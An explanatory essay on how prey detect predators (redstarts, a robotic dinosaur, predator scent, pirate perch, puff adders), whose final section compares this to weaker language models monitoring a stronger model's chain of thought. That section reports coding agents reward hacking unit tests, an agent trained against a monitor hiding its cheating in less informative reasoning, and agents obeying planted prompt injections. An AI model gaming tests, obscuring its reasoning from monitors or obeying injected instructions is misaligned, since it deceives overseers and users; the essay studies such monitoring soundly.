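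Redstarts may also influence which way the insects go, as the snake does with fish. The raised tail is a stronger stimulus than the head, and *Sensory exploitation of prey* (Jabłoński, 2001) found that flies escaped away from a model's tail and towards the space in front of its forehead. A real bird could probably see them there with both eyes, which would make them easier to intercept. In the wild, 80% of redstarts' chases went in a direction consistent with this. That figure may overstate how well the display steers insects, because a bird is more likely to chase an insect it can see well. The tests with models don't have this problem.

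The best evidence that the display brings in more food comes from a related species, the slate-throated redstart. Mumme (2002), in *Scare Tactics in a Neotropical Warbler*, caught pairs that were feeding nestlings in Costa Rica. He inked over the white tips of one partner's outer tail feathers and, as a control, put the same ink on the other partner's black feathers. Birds with white tips attacked an insect after 20.9% of the hops they made with their tails spread, compared with 7.6% for birds with blackened tips. The blackened birds also brought their nestlings food less often, so they did not make up the loss by hunting in other ways. Mumme notes that Piotr Jabłoński had found similar results for the painted redstart in 1999.

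The insects that redstarts flush also tend to be bigger than the prey they peck off bark or leaves. Jabłoński and Lee (2018), in *Painted Redstarts (Myioborus Pictus) Attack Larger Prey when Using Flush-Pursue Strategy*, estimated the size of 32 insects that painted redstarts chased and 52 prey items that they pecked. The median chased insect was between half the length of the bird's bill and its full length, while the median pecked item was under 2 mm long. This could partly be because redstarts don't chase the smallest insects they flush.

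### A robotic dinosaur and living grasshoppers

Some small dinosaurs had stiff feathers on their forelimbs and tails long before any could fly. In *Escape behaviors in prey and the evolution of pennaceous plumage in dinosaurs*, Park, Son and colleagues (2024) proposed that these dinosaurs used the feathers to flush prey, as redstarts do. To test part of the idea, the researchers built a robot with the proportions of *Caudipteryx*, a flightless feathered dinosaur, and placed it in front of wild grasshoppers in South Korea.

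From 35 cm away, the robot made 27 of 30 grasshoppers flee by spreading its feathered forelimbs, pausing and folding them again. When it only folded them, 7 of 20 fled. The robot stood still during each display, so the grasshoppers were not reacting to an approach. They were not reacting to the noise of its motors either, since a recording of it made only 2 of 46 grasshoppers jump. Feathers near the tips of the forelimbs worked better than the same area of feathers close to the body, presumably because the tips move further. White patches made more grasshoppers flee, as in redstarts, and so did a larger tail fan.

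Park and colleagues also recorded from the grasshoppers' looming pathway, which has also been studied in locusts, while the grasshoppers watched an animated dinosaur make the display. The pathway's firing peaked as the forelimbs opened and again as they closed, and both peaks were higher when the animation included feathers. These recordings provide some of the direct evidence that the redstart comparison lacked, although they come from only three grasshoppers.

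The experiments support the general claim that a stationary animal can set off a looming alarm by spreading its limbs. They are much weaker evidence about dinosaurs, because nobody knows whether *Caudipteryx* moved like this or chased insects, and the robot never tried to catch any.

### Why prey keep a reflex that can kill them

Natural selection has not removed the reflex that sometimes sends fish into a snake's mouth. The usual explanation is what the biologist Richard Dawkins called the rare enemy effect, in which a reflex that works against common predators persists because prey seldom meet the predator that exploits it.

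To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose that a fish population faces 100 attacks, 95 from common predators and five from tentacled snakes. A fish must turn away from the disturbance to survive a common predator, but turning away is fatal when the attacker is a snake.

| How often fish turn away from the disturbance | Survive common predators, of 95 | Survive the snake, of 5 | Total survivors |
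|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 80% of the time | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Half of the time | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If *q* is the share of attacks in which fish turn away, the number of survivors is 95*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 + 90*q*. This number is highest at *q* = 1, so the best policy is to always turn away, even though every fish that meets the snake then dies.

Real attacks are less clear-cut. Let *s* be the snake's share of attacks, *B* the amount by which the reflex raises a fish's chance of surviving a common predator, and *C* the amount by which it lowers the chance of surviving the snake. Fish do better with the reflex if

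$$(1-s)\,B > s\,C$$

Akst's capture rates suggest that *C* is about 0.15 compared with turning the other way. With *s* at 5%, the reflex improves a fish's overall chance of survival if it raises survival against common predators by at least 0.8 percentage points. If it raised that survival by 50 points, which is again an invented figure, the snake would have to make more than three quarters of all attacks before fish did better without the reflex.

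Not reacting at all might be a better alternative. Catania told Vanderbilt University that the snake almost always misses fish that don't react. If such fish always survived, *C* would be about 0.65 and the snake's share would have to exceed 43%. Either way, the snake need not be very rare, which fits Catania's view that fish would evolve a defence if tentacled snakes became their dominant predator.

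This explanation assumes that these predators make only a small share of the attacks on their prey, which nobody in these studies checked. Catania says only that fish seem likely to meet tentacled snakes less often than other predators. Park and colleagues note that flush-pursuers make up a small proportion of the bird species that hunt in the same places, but a few birds that hunt often could still make many of the attacks.

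There is better evidence that the reflexes are worth having. Jabłoński and Strausfeld (2001), in *Exploitation of an Ancient Escape Circuit by an Avian Predator*, report that painted redstarts catch many flies whose escapes depend on giant fibres. These neurons also help fruit flies escape damselflies, so a fly that lost the circuit might escape some redstarts but fall victim to other predators.

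Catania gave Akst another example of the effect, in which people are the rare enemies. Worm grunters, who collect earthworms for bait, make the soil vibrate. The worms come to the surface, as they would to escape a digging mole, and the collectors pick them up.

### Would unpredictable prey do better?

Prey could make themselves harder to exploit by varying their escapes, which should help most against a predator that adjusts to their habits. Suppose prey flee left or right, and a predator must commit to one side in advance and succeeds if it guesses correctly. A predator adapted to the prey's habit always picks the likelier side. It catches 80% of prey that flee left 80% of the time, but only 50% of prey that choose a side at random with equal odds, which is the lowest rate prey can achieve.

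The table shows that if fish turned the wrong way 20% of the time, the snake would catch one fewer, but common predators would catch 19 more. Escape direction should therefore vary little where one direction is usually much safer, and more where several are about equally safe.

In the trials with adult snakes, 22% of fish did not turn towards the snake's head, and in those with newborn snakes, the minnow turned towards the feint in 14 of its 88 C-starts. Catania thinks that some variability is built into the reflex and that it saves some fish. Fish that turned away from the snake's head were caught less often, which supports his second claim. But even if the variability helps against the snake, it need not have evolved as a defence. It could be error or a response to a different cue. In one strike that Catania describes, the feint failed and the fish turned away from the snake's approaching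 head, which looks more like a correct response to the danger than chance.

These experiments also don't show that fish living alongside the snake have no defence. They used fathead minnows and mosquitofish, which are native to North America and whose ancestors did not evolve with tentacled snakes. Fish from the snake's rivers might turn less predictably or ignore a weak feint. Comparing them with members of the same species from waters without the snake would show whether the rare enemy explanation is needed.

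Insects can also respond by staying where they are. In *Escape Behavior of Neotropical Homopterans in Response to a Flush–Pursuit Predator*, Galatowitsch and Mumme (2004) presented model redstarts to sap-sucking insects in Costa Rica. Camouflaged species were the least likely to flee, and species with structural defences the most likely. An insect that the bird hasn't seen has little to gain by taking off, so camouflage works well with stillness. The combination probably evolved in response to predators that search by sight, which would make resistance to flushing a by-product.

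The birds seem to have adapted to their prey in turn. The model with the local redstarts' plumage flushed more insects than models of redstarts from elsewhere, whether those had more or less white than the local birds.

The most familiar case of unpredictable escape is moths, many of which fly erratically when a bat is close. These moths survived better than earless moths, but that is weak evidence that unpredictability itself helps, because earless moths get no warning from a bat's calls. A fairer test would give two groups of prey the same warning and let only one vary its escape.

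## Predator scent and predators that prey do not recognise

Bat calls, looming and moving water warn prey only while a predator is close. Scent lasts longer, because urine and droppings stay behind after the predator has left. Some of the odour comes from the predator's body chemistry, which should make it harder to suppress than a call.

### A smell that carnivores share

Laboratory rats avoid the urine of lions and coyotes, although they have never met either animal. In *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey* (2011), Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues found a compound that helps explain this. They put genes for mouse smell receptors into cultured human cells and added urine from several species. One receptor, TAAR4, responded to bobcat and mountain lion urine but not to urine from mice, rats or people. They separated bobcat urine into its components and traced the response to 2-phenylethylamine,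 which the body makes from the amino acid phenylalanine.

Next they measured the compound in 123 urine samples from 38 species of mammal. Its concentration was above 2 micromoles per litre in 18 of the 19 carnivores and in none of the other 19 species. Lions had the most, at 340 micromoles per litre, while 11 of the non-carnivores had too little to detect. The carnivores' average was more than 50 times that of any other order. An alarm set at 2 micromoles per litre would have a hit rate of 95% and no false alarms across these species. However, a cut-off that fits one set of samples so well would probably do worse on another.

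Ferrero and colleagues tested whether the compound itself repels rodents by putting 12 rats in a square arena with an odour in one corner. The rats spent 27% of their time in that quarter of the arena when it held only water, 5% when it held lion urine and 8% when it held pure 2-phenylethylamine. A closely related chemical had no effect, so the rats weren't avoiding just any strong smell. But the dose of pure 2-phenylethylamine was more than 100 times the amount in a millilitre of lion urine.

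A second experiment tested 2-phenylethylamine at the amount naturally present in lion urine. Ferrero and colleagues diluted the urine tenfold and added an enzyme, MAO-B, that broke down the compound until they could no longer detect it. Rats then showed no significant avoidance of the urine. When the researchers blocked the enzyme and restored the original amount of the compound, the rats avoided the urine as strongly as before. Any other compounds the enzyme may have destroyed would still have been missing from the restored urine, so their loss can't explain the lack of avoidance.

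2-phenylethylamine comes close to being an index. Phenylalanine is an essential nutrient, and meat-eaters take in a lot of it. If eating meat unavoidably raises the level of 2-phenylethylamine, a carnivore could lose the smell only by changing its diet. Ferrero and colleagues call this an attractive explanation, but they didn't confirm it. Changing how much protein mice and rats ate didn't change their levels of the compound. Carnivores may respond to diet differently from rodents, or they may process phenylalanine differently whatever they eat. They may also release the compound on purpose in scent marks.

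There are other reasons to think carnivores might be able to reduce the smell. Levels of the compound in 11 bobcat samples ranged from 5 to 73 micromoles per litre. Mammals also make MAO-B, so a carnivore might evolve to break down more of the compound before it reaches the urine. None of the experiments measured how much this would harm the animal, which determines how good an index the compound is.

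Later studies support the compound as a warning but suggest that the warning is incomplete. *Fear effects on bank voles* found that it kept voles away from food better than any other predator compound tested, while a compound from fox droppings attracted them. In *The olfactory hole-board test in rats*, rats avoided urine from a puma and from a mona monkey, which eats both plants and animals, but not from an elk. The same paper notes that big cats have much more of the compound than ferrets, foxes and domestic cats. The strength of the smell is therefore a poor guide to danger, because domestic cats are a greater threat to rats than lions are.

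Wild rats may also ignore predator scent when they have little reason to worry. The evidence comes from *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food in a Familiar Habitat*. A scent mark shows that a predator has been there, perhaps hours ago, so it may be too weak a warning to justify giving up a meal in a place the rat knows well.

Rodents probably don't rely on a single compound to detect predators. *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors in prey species?* notes that mammals generally convey complex messages with mixtures. *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants in CD-1 Mice, Human Subjects, and Spider Monkeys* reports that carnivore odour also includes sulphur compounds from the digestion of meat. If a predator stopped producing one of these compounds, prey might still detect it by the others.

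### A fish that pond animals do not avoid

Treefrogs and water beetles looking for a pond usually avoid water that smells of fish, which would eat them or their young. William Resetarits and Christopher Binckley tested this with caged fish, which could scent the water but not eat anything that arrived, and recorded where treefrogs laid their eggs and where beetles settled. The animals avoided every fish tested except the pirate perch, a North American ambush predator up to 14 cm long, according to *Research finds pirate perch probably use chemical camouflage to fool prey* (2013).

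Pirate perch are dangerous to tadpoles, so harmlessness cannot explain this. In *A wolf in sheep's clothing*, Bohenek, Pintar and colleagues (2022) put 200 newly hatched gray treefrog tadpoles into each of 36 outdoor tanks. Some tanks had a free pirate perch or green sunfish, some had a caged one, and some had no fish. Free pirate perch killed about as many tadpoles as free sunfish did, and few tadpoles survived with either.

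Caged sunfish greatly reduced the survival of treefrog tadpoles without touching them, probably because constantly sensing danger stressed the tadpoles. Caged pirate perch reduced survival much less, though it was still lower than in tanks without fish. In a similar experiment with mole salamanders, no caged fish affected survival, so only the treefrog experiment showed this difference. Free sunfish also slowed the growth of the amphibians that survived them, but free pirate perch did not.

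Bohenek and colleagues consider two explanations: either the prey have not learned or evolved to fear this fish, or the fish hides its smell. They favour the second, because treefrogs and pirate perch have long lived in the same places. They concede that nobody knows whether prey rarely encounter pirate perch. If such encounters are rare, the rare enemy effect could apply here too, and treefrogs might gain little from recognising pirate perch.

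It is also unclear how pirate perch would hide. Resetarits told Scientific American that the fish might be hard to detect, hard to identify correctly, or give off nothing other animals can smell. Resetarits, Breech and colleagues (2022), in *Cue reduction or general cue masking do not underlie generalized chemical camouflage*, ruled out two simpler possibilities. If each fish just gave off less scent, a large group should repel insects, but adding more pirate perch did not change how many insects settled or which species did. If pirate perch gave off something that covered fish odour, they should also hide other fish species, and they did not.

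Resetarits and colleagues conclude that pirate perch have a smell of their own, which other animals either can't detect or don't connect with danger. Animals that can't detect the smell will never learn to avoid it, but those that detect it without connecting it with danger might learn after a few attacks. Trying to train treefrog tadpoles to associate the smell with harm would help show which explanation is right. Earlier work cited by Bohenek and colleagues found that southern leopard frog tadpoles change their behaviour around pirate perch, so at least one species seems able to detect them.

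This evidence doesn't show that the pirate perch's smell evolved as a disguise. The species is the only living member of its family, so it might smell unlike other fish simply because it is not closely related to most of them, with concealment as a by-product.

### A snake that dogs cannot pick out

The puff adder, a heavy African viper, lies in ambush for long periods and usually stays still when a larger animal approaches. Dogs and mongooses often pass wild puff adders without noticing them, although a motionless snake should be an easy target for animals that hunt by smell. At least 15 of the puff adder's 42 known predators hunt mainly this way. In *An ambusher's arsenal*, Miller, Maritz and colleagues (2015) tested whether such animals can smell the snake at all. In this case the ambush predator is the prey, and the animals hunting it are in the position of the weak monitor.

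Researchers trained four pet dogs to sniff a cloth that had touched a snake, then find another cloth from the same snake among six jars. Three of the other jars held cloths that had touched only the snake's washed terrarium or, for wild snakes, nearby plants, and two held clean cloths. Neither the dogs nor their handlers knew which jar was correct. A random guess would be right 17% of the time. The dogs found the right cloth in 81 to 96% of trials for five species of snake that actively search for food, but in only 6% for captive puff adders and 16% for wild ones.

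In 50 trials with captive puff adders, the dogs chose the snake's cloth three times, a clean cloth twice and a terrarium cloth 45 times. These choices show that they could tell when a cloth had touched something, but not when it had touched a snake. If they had chosen at random among the four scented cloths, they would have picked the snake's about 12 times. This shortfall was not significant in Miller and colleagues' test, but it could mean that the snake's cloth smelled even less than its terrarium.

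Five meerkats did a similar task. Each of the 50 line-ups had one snake cloth, one terrarium cloth and four clean cloths. The meerkats could mark as many tubes as they liked, so hits can be counted separately from false alarms.

| Cloths the meerkats marked | House snake | Puff adder |
|---|---|---|
| Snake, of 50 | 49 | 49 |
| Snake's terrarium, of 50 | 4 | 47 |
| Clean, of 200 | 0 | 8 |

The hit rate was 98% for both snakes. But the false alarm rate for terrarium cloths rose from 8% to 94% with the puff adder, so a meerkat's mark gave almost no information about whether the snake had been there.

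These results are easier to interpret than those for the pirate perch because the dogs didn't need to know that puff adders are dangerous or good to eat. They had just smelled a cloth carrying the snake's scent and only had to find another that smelled the same, so failing to recognise the snake as important can't explain why they did so badly. Few animals were tested, but both dogs and meerkats failed, and the two are only distantly related.

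Miller and colleagues suggested that a puff adder's slow metabolism might produce less odour. Ashadee Miller later tested this idea for a doctoral thesis and rejected it, because the snake's resting metabolic rate was no lower than that of several other snakes, including species that have an odour. In *Scents and scentability*, Miller also rejected the idea that puff adders carry fewer microbes. Some of the microbes on their scales and in their windpipes might even break down odours. Most of the airborne compounds the snake gives off have no smell, and a waxy acid on its scales might trap others. No one has yet shown that any of these mechanisms hides the snake. The thesis also extended the result to African elephants and a cobra that eats other snakes.

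Puff adders' concealment is incomplete. Dogs found their shed skin 84% of the time, and Miller and colleagues noticed that wild adders always moved elsewhere after shedding. Newborns are also easy to smell. In *When to shed?*, dogs picked out newborn puff adders 89% of the time before their first shed, 57% just after it and 32% two weeks later. The last two figures do not differ significantly, but dogs still detected the young snakes better than adults. Whatever hides the adults seems to develop early in life, so comparing snakes before and after their first shed might help identify it.

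It is less certain that the puff adder hides from its prey. Miller and colleagues filmed rodents that touched waiting adders without seeming to notice them, but did not test rodents in a controlled experiment. They think predators drove the trait's evolution more than prey did. Only about half of the adders in their study population survived each year.

### Predators that are new to their prey

A predator can also escape notice without hiding anything, if its prey have no history with it. Biologists use the term prey naïveté for a failure to recognise a predator, or to respond to it effectively, because of a lack of experience. The missing experience may be the individual's own or that of its ancestors. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* distinguishes four forms, the first three of which biologists often treat as successive levels:

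- The prey does not recognise the predator.
- It recognises the predator but responds in the wrong way.
- It responds in the right way, but the predator is too fast or skilful for the response to work.
- It overreacts, for example by hiding so much that it eats too little.

A better cue helps mainly with the first form, and can make the fourth more likely. Cox and Lima argued in 2006 that naïveté should be worst where a whole kind of predator has been missing. Lakes and rivers are like islands because they are cut off from one another, whereas animals on continents have met many kinds of predator. Sih and colleagues added in 2010 that the outcome should depend on whether a new predator gives off cues that prey already use.

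Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020) pooled 40 studies to test such ideas in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*. Prey were naïve towards introduced predators in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. They were most naïve where no native predator belonged to the same genus as the introduced one. Prey also became less naïve over time, and Anton and colleagues estimate that they may need around 200 generations before they respond to an introduced predator. This would take about 100 years for an animal with two generations a year, and 600 years for one that takes three years to breed.

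Some prey on land are naïve too, despite the average. *Novel predators emit novel cues* notes that tammar wallabies and red-necked pademelons ignore fox droppings, and that Australian bush rats do not avoid the smell of dog droppings. Australia's native mammals evolved with marsupial predators such as quolls and Tasmanian devils, and the paper proposes that they do not recognise foxes, dogs and cats because these predators smell different. If so, these prey rely on odours more specific than those common to meat-eaters.

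Experience with one predator sometimes carries over to a similar one. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* reports that bandicoots avoid domestic dogs on the Australian mainland, where dingoes have lived for thousands of years, but not on an island. Mainland bandicoots have also been exposed to domestic dogs for longer, so experience with dingoes may not fully explain the difference. The same paper describes Pacific island skinks that respond to the smell of the Pacific rat, which has been there for thousands of years, but not to that of the ship rat. The two rats belong to the same genus, so prey may fail to recognise a new predator even when it is closely related to a familiar one.

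Newer work on small mammals suggests that recognition may not have to build up slowly. *Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach et al., 2023) pooled 26 studies of how small mammals respond to the scent of medium-sized predators. The animals were about as wary of introduced predators as of native ones. Their wariness depended on the predator's size relative to its prey, but not on the number of generations since first contact or how closely the introduced predator resembled native ones. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster et al., 2024) likewise found that small mammals were about as wary of fox scent in Australia as in places where foxes are native.

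The findings on native and introduced predators agree, since Anton and colleagues also found no general naïveté on land, but the findings on the effect of time differ. Small mammals may be wary of a new carnivore from the start because they already avoid a smell common to carnivores, which would leave little wariness for later generations to add. Ferrero and colleagues predicted this for 2-phenylethylamine before either analysis appeared. The explanation remains an inference, because neither analysis tested which compounds the animals were responding to.

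The most naïve species might also be missing from the data because introduced predators wiped them out before anyone could test them. Prey can also be equally wary of two predators without being safe from both. For example, a small mammal that avoids fox scent has passed the first level of naïveté but may still be unable to escape a fox.

### How old risks affect responses to new cues

*Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* (Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih, 2019) combines several explanations for these differences in one model based on signal detection. The model includes how much the new predator resembles familiar ones, how common and varied predators were in the prey's past, and how well the prey can tell danger from safety.

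A simpler calculation with the threshold rule from the first section shows how these factors can interact. Let *x* be the strength of an odour. Harmless odours average 0 and those of native predators average *d*, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then exp(*dx* − *d*²/2). If *K* is the threshold that this ratio has to pass, the prey should flee when

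$$x > \frac{d}{2} + \frac{\ln K}{d}$$

Both terms reflect past conditions, because *d* describes the native predators and *K* depends on how common they were. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and a new predator arrives whose odour averages 1. The prey keeps using its old threshold.

| Native predators | Flees harmless odour | Flees native predator | Flees new predator |
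|---|---|---|---|
| Behind 1 odour in 10, *d* = 2 | 27% | 92% | 66% |
| Behind 1 odour in 100, *d* = 2 | 4% | 58% | 21% |
| Behind 1 odour in 10, *d* = 4 | 4% | 99% | 21% |

Prey in the second row, which come from the safer place, miss most of the new predators because they need strong evidence before they flee. Prey in the third row also miss most of them, although their past was as dangerous as that of the prey in the first row. Their native predators had such a distinctive smell that the prey could wait for strong evidence and still detect nearly every one. Waiting for strong evidence makes them poor at detecting a new predator with a fainter version of that smell. A high hit rate on familiar dangers therefore does not guarantee a high hit rate on unfamiliar ones.

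A varied set of past predators should help prey recognise a new predator by its odour, because the odours that signal danger would cover a wider range and the new one would be more likely to fall within it. How common those predators were has a less certain effect, because in Trimmer and colleagues' model, animals in constant danger did better if they became harder to alarm.

Carthey and Blumstein (2018) point out that a predator can also disappear from the prey's habitat, which may change how the prey respond to other predators or to the same one if it returns. In the calculation, its disappearance would lower the chance of danger. If the prey's threshold then rose over the generations, they would move from the first row towards the second.

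### The price of a general cue

Prey can use a general cue to detect new predators when the cue comes from something that any predator of that kind has to do. Any attacker on a straight course looms larger in the prey's view, including one that the prey's ancestors never met. If eating meat does raise 2-phenylethylamine levels, a newly arrived carnivore should smell of it too. The mix of odours that distinguishes a quoll from a fox has no such connection to the danger, so prey that rely on it have to acquire a new response to each new predator.

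However, a general cue also covers animals that pose no threat. Suppose ten carnivore species live in a valley and leave equal amounts of scent, but only three eat voles. A vole that avoids all carnivore scent will be avoiding a harmless species seven times out of ten. A vole that recognises and avoids only the three dangerous species will make far fewer mistakes, but it will ignore an eleventh species that arrives and starts eating voles.

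Real animals make this kind of mistake. Bohenek and colleagues describe eastern fence lizards in North America that learned to flee from fire ants, an invasive species that attacks them. The lizards then also fled from harmless native ants, which they would otherwise eat, so they lost food as well as time. Several species of katydid, a relative of the cricket, can hear bats' calls but do not distinguish bats that hunt them from other bats.

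## Weaker language models that read a stronger model's reasoning

A bat calls to find food, and a moth benefits from hearing it. Similarly, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought for its own use before it answers or acts, and a second model can monitor this text and raise an alarm if it finds signs of misbehaviour.

### What the monitor sees

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this reward usually depends on the final answer and affects the reasoning only indirectly. The reasoning can therefore contain things that would lose the model reward if they appeared in its answer, such as a plan to cheat.

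Biologists would call the chain of thought a cue rather than a signal, because training shapes it to help the model succeed, not to inform anyone. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation as a difference between two tasks. Training produces the text to earn a high reward, and a monitor uses it to predict what the model will do. The monitor can succeed only if text that helps the model earn reward also happens to contain the information needed for that prediction.

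An action-only monitor reads the agent's tool calls and final answer, while a reasoning-only monitor reads only the chain of thought. Other monitors read all of these, and researchers often call them "chain-of-thought monitors" too, which can make it hard to tell how much the reasoning contributes by itself.

Like a proximal cue, the chain of thought comes shortly before the harmful act and can be very plain. In one example below, an agent that was about to cheat on a coding task wrote "Let's hack". A monitor that reads this doesn't have to work out the agent's aims, because the agent has stated them.

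But calling this a "cheap cue" is a stretch. A hermit crab hides from anything that expands in its view, whereas a monitor has to understand language and enough programming to tell a cheat from a legitimate shortcut. It also has to notice when a model considers cheating and decides against it. The monitor's ability therefore matters much more than it would for a simple cue.

Whether the text is also an index depends on how much the agent needs it. An agent that can't carry out a complicated cheat without writing out the steps would lose a lot by omitting them, but one that doesn't need to write them would lose nothing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists this need as the first of five conditions for monitoring to work. The other four are that the text is readable, that it reflects what the model computed, that the monitor catches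 the harmful behaviour, and that the reasoning adds something to what the actions show.

### GPT-4o and a stronger coding agent

The best-known test of the last two conditions is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model, then the company's most advanced, during its training. The agent had to add features to software so that it passed a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer, was asked whether the agent had tried to cheat the tests.

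During training, the agent discovered two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so Baker and colleagues could later find instances with a simple text search and measure how many each monitor had caught.

| Monitor and what it saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both together | Share of alarms that matched either exploit |
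|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning and actions | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Seeing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's hit rate from 60% to 95%, perhaps partly by lowering its threshold for raising an alarm. We can roughly check this using the last column. For every 100 uses of the two exploits, the action-only monitor caught 60 and raised about 14 other alarms, while the monitor with the reasoning caught 95 and raised about 28 others. The extra 35 catches came with only about 14 extra alarms, and some of those were correct, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating and the agent had other ways to cheat.

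A search for two strings would have outperformed both monitors, just as Kezendirane's two-rule check outperformed the language models it was compared with. But someone has to notice an exploit before writing a rule for it. GPT-4o detected the skipped tests before the researchers did. It also caught tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as recovering a reference solution that someone had forgotten to delete. The main advantage of reading the reasoning over using a fixed rule is that it can reveal exploits nobody has written a rule for, though nobody knows how many exploits both the monitor and the researchers missed.

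The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini shows that a monitor can be too weak. The smaller model often failed to give a verdict, so Baker and colleagues suspect that it struggled with long prompts and instructions more than with recognising cheating. Either way, it missed seven of every eight exploits in the same training run. This is a problem for *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which treats monitorability as a property of the watched model alone.

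GPT-4o failed in a different way. Baker and colleagues print two cases in which it described the exploit correctly but treated it as acceptable. In one, the agent had also written some working code. In the other, GPT-4o classed the skipped tests as covering only optional features. With a stricter prompt, GPT-4o might have flagged both, perhaps with more false alarms.

Baker and colleagues also tested a monitor that read only the reasoning of a less advanced agent. Halfway through that agent's training, the monitor caught almost all of its cheating. When they trained an agent against this monitor, the agent continued to cheat, but its reasoning became far less informative.

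The method also has a weakness that doesn't depend on such training. Baker and colleagues found that reasoning monitors were less effective against simple tricks, such as using phrases or formatting that the scoring software happens to favour. An agent can pick up such a habit without ever reasoning about it in words.

### Three kinds of test and one score

Cheating on unit tests is only one of the things a developer might want to detect. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a broader set of 13 evaluations, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. They come in three kinds:

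- Intervention tests change the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the agent's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
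- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether the agent cheated.

The evaluations use g-mean², the hit rate multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases left unflagged), so a perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags a random share *f* of cases has a hit rate of *f* and a true negative rate of 1 − *f*, so it scores *f*(1 − *f*). That score is highest, at 0.25, when the monitor flags half the cases, and falls to 0 when it flags all or none of them.

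The score is low for monitors that always or never raise an alarm, but it can be nearly the same for monitors that behave very differently. With the checklist prompt, Kezendirane's 8-billion-parameter monitor caught nearly everything but raised many false alarms, and it scores 0.40. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed most exploits but raised almost no false alarms, and it scores 0.42. The score is therefore little help to a developer who needs to avoid one kind of error more than the other.

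In almost every test, monitors did considerably better when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with clearer reasoning. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax".

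The monitors also did better with more computation. When several models monitored GPT-5 Thinking, the larger ones generally did better, and those that could reason improved when they reasoned for longer. With o4-mini as the agent, longer reasoning raised the monitor's score faster when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. A weak monitor can therefore make up for some of its weakness by reasoning longer about each case, provided it has something informative to read.

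Asking the agent a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything sketchy, gave monitors more to read. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the agent wrote before replying, so the agents were less open in their replies than in their reasoning.

These results describe models from 2025. In two large training runs at the time, more reinforcement learning did not appear to make the reasoning less informative, but that finding is now out of date. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Even with the 2025 models, monitors did badly on one test, in which they had to tell from the reasoning whether a model was tailoring its moral judgements to please the user.

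### When the evidence is there and the monitor misreads it

If a monitor misses something, either the reasoning didn't reveal it or the monitor failed to understand what it read. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. They studied prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will obey it instead of the user.

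They replayed a simulated task up to the moment when the agent first read the planted instruction, then let the agent continue several times from that point. In some cases, it obeyed in one run and resisted in another from the same point. They also cut off each run's reasoning at 30%, 50% or 70% of its length and had the agent continue four times from the cut. If it obeyed all four times, the outcome was in effect already settled at the cut. The share of continuations in which it obeyed is used to estimate how well an ideal reader could predict the outcome from the text so far.

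Jia and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it rated a run that obeyed a planted instruction as riskier than one that resisted it, when both runs had started from the same point. Guessing would score 0.5. In simulated banking tasks, when 30% of the reasoning had been written, the benchmark was 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.50, and DeepSeek-v4-flash with its own reasoning switched off scored 0.53, even though both monitors had been told what the instruction was.

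Across all tasks and cut-off points, these two monitors fell significantly short of the benchmark in all 15 comparisons. Three stronger monitors, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning switched on, fell significantly short in 3 of 18. The same DeepSeek model was in the weaker group with reasoning switched off, so letting a monitor reason before it answers can make a large difference.

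Most of the weak monitors' misses were misreadings. In 33 runs of the banking tasks, the agent had already committed to obeying the planted instruction halfway through its reasoning. Both weak monitors scored nine of these runs below 30 out of 100, although the reasoning in seven of the nine discussed the instruction. In another example, the agent considered whether the attacker's bank account was a different account or a typing error. Both weak monitors gave this reasoning the lowest scores, while all three strong monitors flagged it.

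"Weak" here means weak compared with other monitors. Most of these comparisons used an agent with 8 billion parameters, which is probably no more capable than GPT-4o. That makes the result more worrying than it first appears, because GPT-4o misread reasoning it should have been able to follow. Jia and colleagues gave every monitor the same prompt, and added the strong monitors only after seeing how badly the weak ones did.

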